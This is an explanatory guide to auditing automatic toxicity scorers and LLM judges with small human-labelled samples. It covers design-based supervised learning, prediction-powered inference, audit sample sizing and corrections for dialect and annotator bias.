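Researchers often need a regression, not just an average, for example to ask whether posts in African American English (AAE) are more toxic than others on the same topic. Ignoring labelling errors can make the regression's confidence intervals unreliable even when the labels are quite accurate. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

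Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), gives each text a corrected label that can go into the regression:

corrected label = predicted label + (1/π) × (human label − predicted label)

Here π is the probability that the text was chosen for the audit. The second part applies only to audited texts, and other texts keep the predicted label. The prediction can be the scorer's label or the output of a model that combines that label with other information.

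Suppose people audit 400 out of 10,000 texts at random, so π is 1/25. If the scorer wrongly flags 25 similar harmless texts, the audit will include one of them on average. When it includes exactly one, the other 24 each count as 1, and the audited text counts as 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. The total is zero, which is correct because all 25 texts are harmless. DSL corrects the analysis rather than the dataset, since a label of −24 makes no sense for an individual text.

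DSL requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for hand-labeling. A builder can therefore hand-label a larger share of some kinds of text, but can't leave any out or add new texts from a different source later. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets and found little bias and reliable confidence intervals.

### Correcting language-model judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to scores from language models that grade text. It argues that the same error rates can be reused on new test data if the judge's answers depend only on whether a response is correct.

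*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one correction between two models can mislead when the judge is better at scoring one model's answers than the other's. The judge's quality, J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so random guessing gives 0. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

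Sharing a correction between groups of people has the same problem. In the main example, the scorer's specificity is 95% for A and 85% for B, so an auditor who pools equal numbers from each group estimates 90% for both. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives toxic rates of 4.4% for A and 15.6% for B, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. This widens the false gap from 9 points to 11. A pooled PPI correction would subtract 8 points from both groups and leave the gap at 9. Each group needs its own audit sample. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives each part of the data its own weight as well as its own correction.

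The judge must also be built without the audit texts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that PPI is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the audit data. Using the audited texts as prompt examples or to choose a threshold will make the judge look more accurate than it is. Part of the sample should stay unused until the judge is final.

Very small audits are unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few human labels, and its software does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15. Above that minimum, the method's false alarm rate stayed near the intended level in simulations with no true difference, even when the judge had several biases at once. Fifteen labels are still far too few for rare properties, since a sample of 15 texts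 with a 10% toxic rate contains only one or two toxic texts.

### How large the audit sample should be

The size depends on the figure the auditor needs. For a gap in false-positive rates between two groups, with a random sample of the same size from each:

labels per group ≈ 1.96² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (h × m²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected false-positive rates, h is the share of texts that are harmless, and m is the acceptable margin. With rates of 5% and 15%, 400 labels per group give a margin of 4.3 points, and a margin of 2 points requires about 1,870 labels per group.

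Using the scorer's labels on the remaining texts reduces this number. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, predict the missing human labels from the scores, separately for each group. In two medical audits this halved the variance, which is equivalent to doubling the number of human labels. The approach works because a false-positive rate depends partly on the flag rate:

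false-positive rate = (share flagged − share flagged and toxic) / (1 − share toxic)

The share flagged comes from all the scored texts, so the audit only has to supply the other two shares.

Stratifying the sample helps further. Under Neyman allocation, a standard rule that *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes, the more people's labels vary within a stratum, the more of its texts should go into the sample. Each stratum's number of labels is proportional to its share of the texts times the standard deviation of its human labels. In B, 40% of flagged texts are toxic but only 1.3% of unflagged ones are, so the flagged texts vary much more. They make up 22.5% of the texts, but the rule assigns them 223 of the 400 labels instead of about 90. These are the approximate margins for B, in percentage points:

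| How the audit uses 400 labels | Toxic share | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels alone | 2.9 | 3.7 | 9 |
| Random sample plus all scored texts | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 223 flagged and 177 unflagged, plus all scored texts | 2.0 | 1.5 | 12 |

The drawback, shown in the last column, is that a sample of 177 would contain only about two missed toxic texts, which are always unflagged. An auditor who cares about missed hate should instead label more of the unflagged texts that score just below the threshold.

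The rule depends on standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes estimating them from a pilot sample. A longer pilot gives more reliable estimates but leaves fewer labels to allocate. In the paper's main comparison, the version with a pilot used half of the budget for the pilot, after collecting three initial labels per question.

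A builder who doesn't have human ratings for the whole dataset should keep a few labels in every score band, even where people always seem to agree. Otherwise, an unexpected cluster of hateful content that the scorer missed will go unnoticed. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that human ratings didn't vary at all in the five lowest score bands of one dataset, so labels there added nothing. But the researchers could see this only because they had all the human ratings.

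Neyman allocation can also leave small groups with too few labels. If the aim is to estimate one rate for the whole corpus, a group with 1% of the texts gets only a handful. To compare groups, the auditor should first choose a margin of error for each group and then stratify within each group.

### When the group is unknown

If a classifier guesses which texts are in AAE, its errors can create or hide a gap, as the earlier slang example showed. The same correction can fix this, with the classifier as a second scorer. The auditors record two things about each sampled text: whether it is toxic and whether it is really in AAE. They then estimate two shares of the whole corpus:

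toxic rate in AAE = share of texts that are toxic and in AAE / share of texts in AAE

For the numerator, the automatic label is 1 if the scorer flags the text and the classifier marks it as AAE, and the human label is 1 if both are true. PPI can correct this share and the denominator as it would any other share.

Finding enough AAE texts is difficult. If AAE makes up 1% of a corpus, a random sample of 400 contains about four AAE texts. Auditors can find more by oversampling the texts that the classifier selects, and DSL's weights account for the unequal sampling probabilities. But Deas and colleagues found AAE features in only about 30% of the C4 documents with a dialect probability above 0.8, so confirming 400 AAE texts would mean reading about 1,300. The auditors also have to sample texts that the classifier rejected, because some of those will be in AAE too.

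Readers can judge a text's dialect but not its author's race. If no authors have stated their own group, the builder can still correct figures by language or source, but can only report a range for the comparison between groups.

### When the human labels are biased

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If annotators share the scorer's bias, as in the earlier variant of this example, they label 23.5% of B's texts toxic. PPI then moves the scorer's 22.5% up to 23.5%, which is further from the true 10% than the estimate in any other example. The untuned margin is only 1.3 points, the narrowest in any of the examples, because agreement between the scorer and the annotators narrows the margin even when both are wrong.

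More labels from the same annotators won't help. An auditor can measure their bias by hiding matched pairs in the labelling queue, such as harmless messages written in both dialects, and comparing how often annotators mark each version as toxic. If they wrongly mark a share β of a group's harmless texts and miss no toxic ones, the true rate is:

true rate = (human rate − β) / (1 − β)

With a human rate of 23.5%, a β of 0.15 gives a true rate of 10%, and a β of 0.05 gives 19.5%. Pairs rarely represent all of a group's texts, so reporting the result for a range of β values is better than picking one.

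Labels may need less correction if the annotators know the dialect and know which texts are in it. If different pools of annotators still lead to different conclusions about the scorer, the auditor should report every conclusion, because no formula can determine which pool's definition of toxicity is right.

### Accepting, correcting or replacing a scorer

The builder should choose the largest acceptable gap before seeing the results, based on how a gap of that size would affect the data. If a filter processes a million harmless texts from each group, a gap of 3 percentage points in false-positive rates means it wrongly removes 30,000 more texts from one group than from the other.

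The lack of a statistically significant gap between groups is not enough to accept a scorer. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero, but almost any scorer would pass this test in a small audit. A stricter rule is to accept the scorer only if the whole interval lies within the chosen limit. If both groups have a false-positive rate of 5%, 400 random labels per group give a margin of error of about 3.2 points from the human labels alone, so even a measured gap of zero wouldn't meet a 3-point limit. About 1,000 labels per group would reduce the margin to 2 points.

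| Audit result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The intervals for all relevant gaps lie within the limit | Accept the scorer for this use |
| An interval extends beyond the limit, but the gap could still be acceptable | Label more texts, or treat the scorer as biased |
| The gap is too large, but the project needs only totals | Keep the scorer and correct each group's figure with its own audit sample |
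| The gap is too large, but toxic texts score well above harmless ones within each group | Recalibrate or change the thresholds, then audit again on new texts |
| The scorer can't separate toxic from harmless texts in one group | Replace it for that group, or use human labels |

The relevant gaps include those in missed toxic texts as well as false positives. For totals, the weight λ is also a useful guide. If it is close to zero for a group, the scorer adds almost nothing to the human labels, and the builder might as well report the human labels alone.

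Acceptance applies only to the texts, threshold and scorer version in the audit. A replacement has to pass the same tests.
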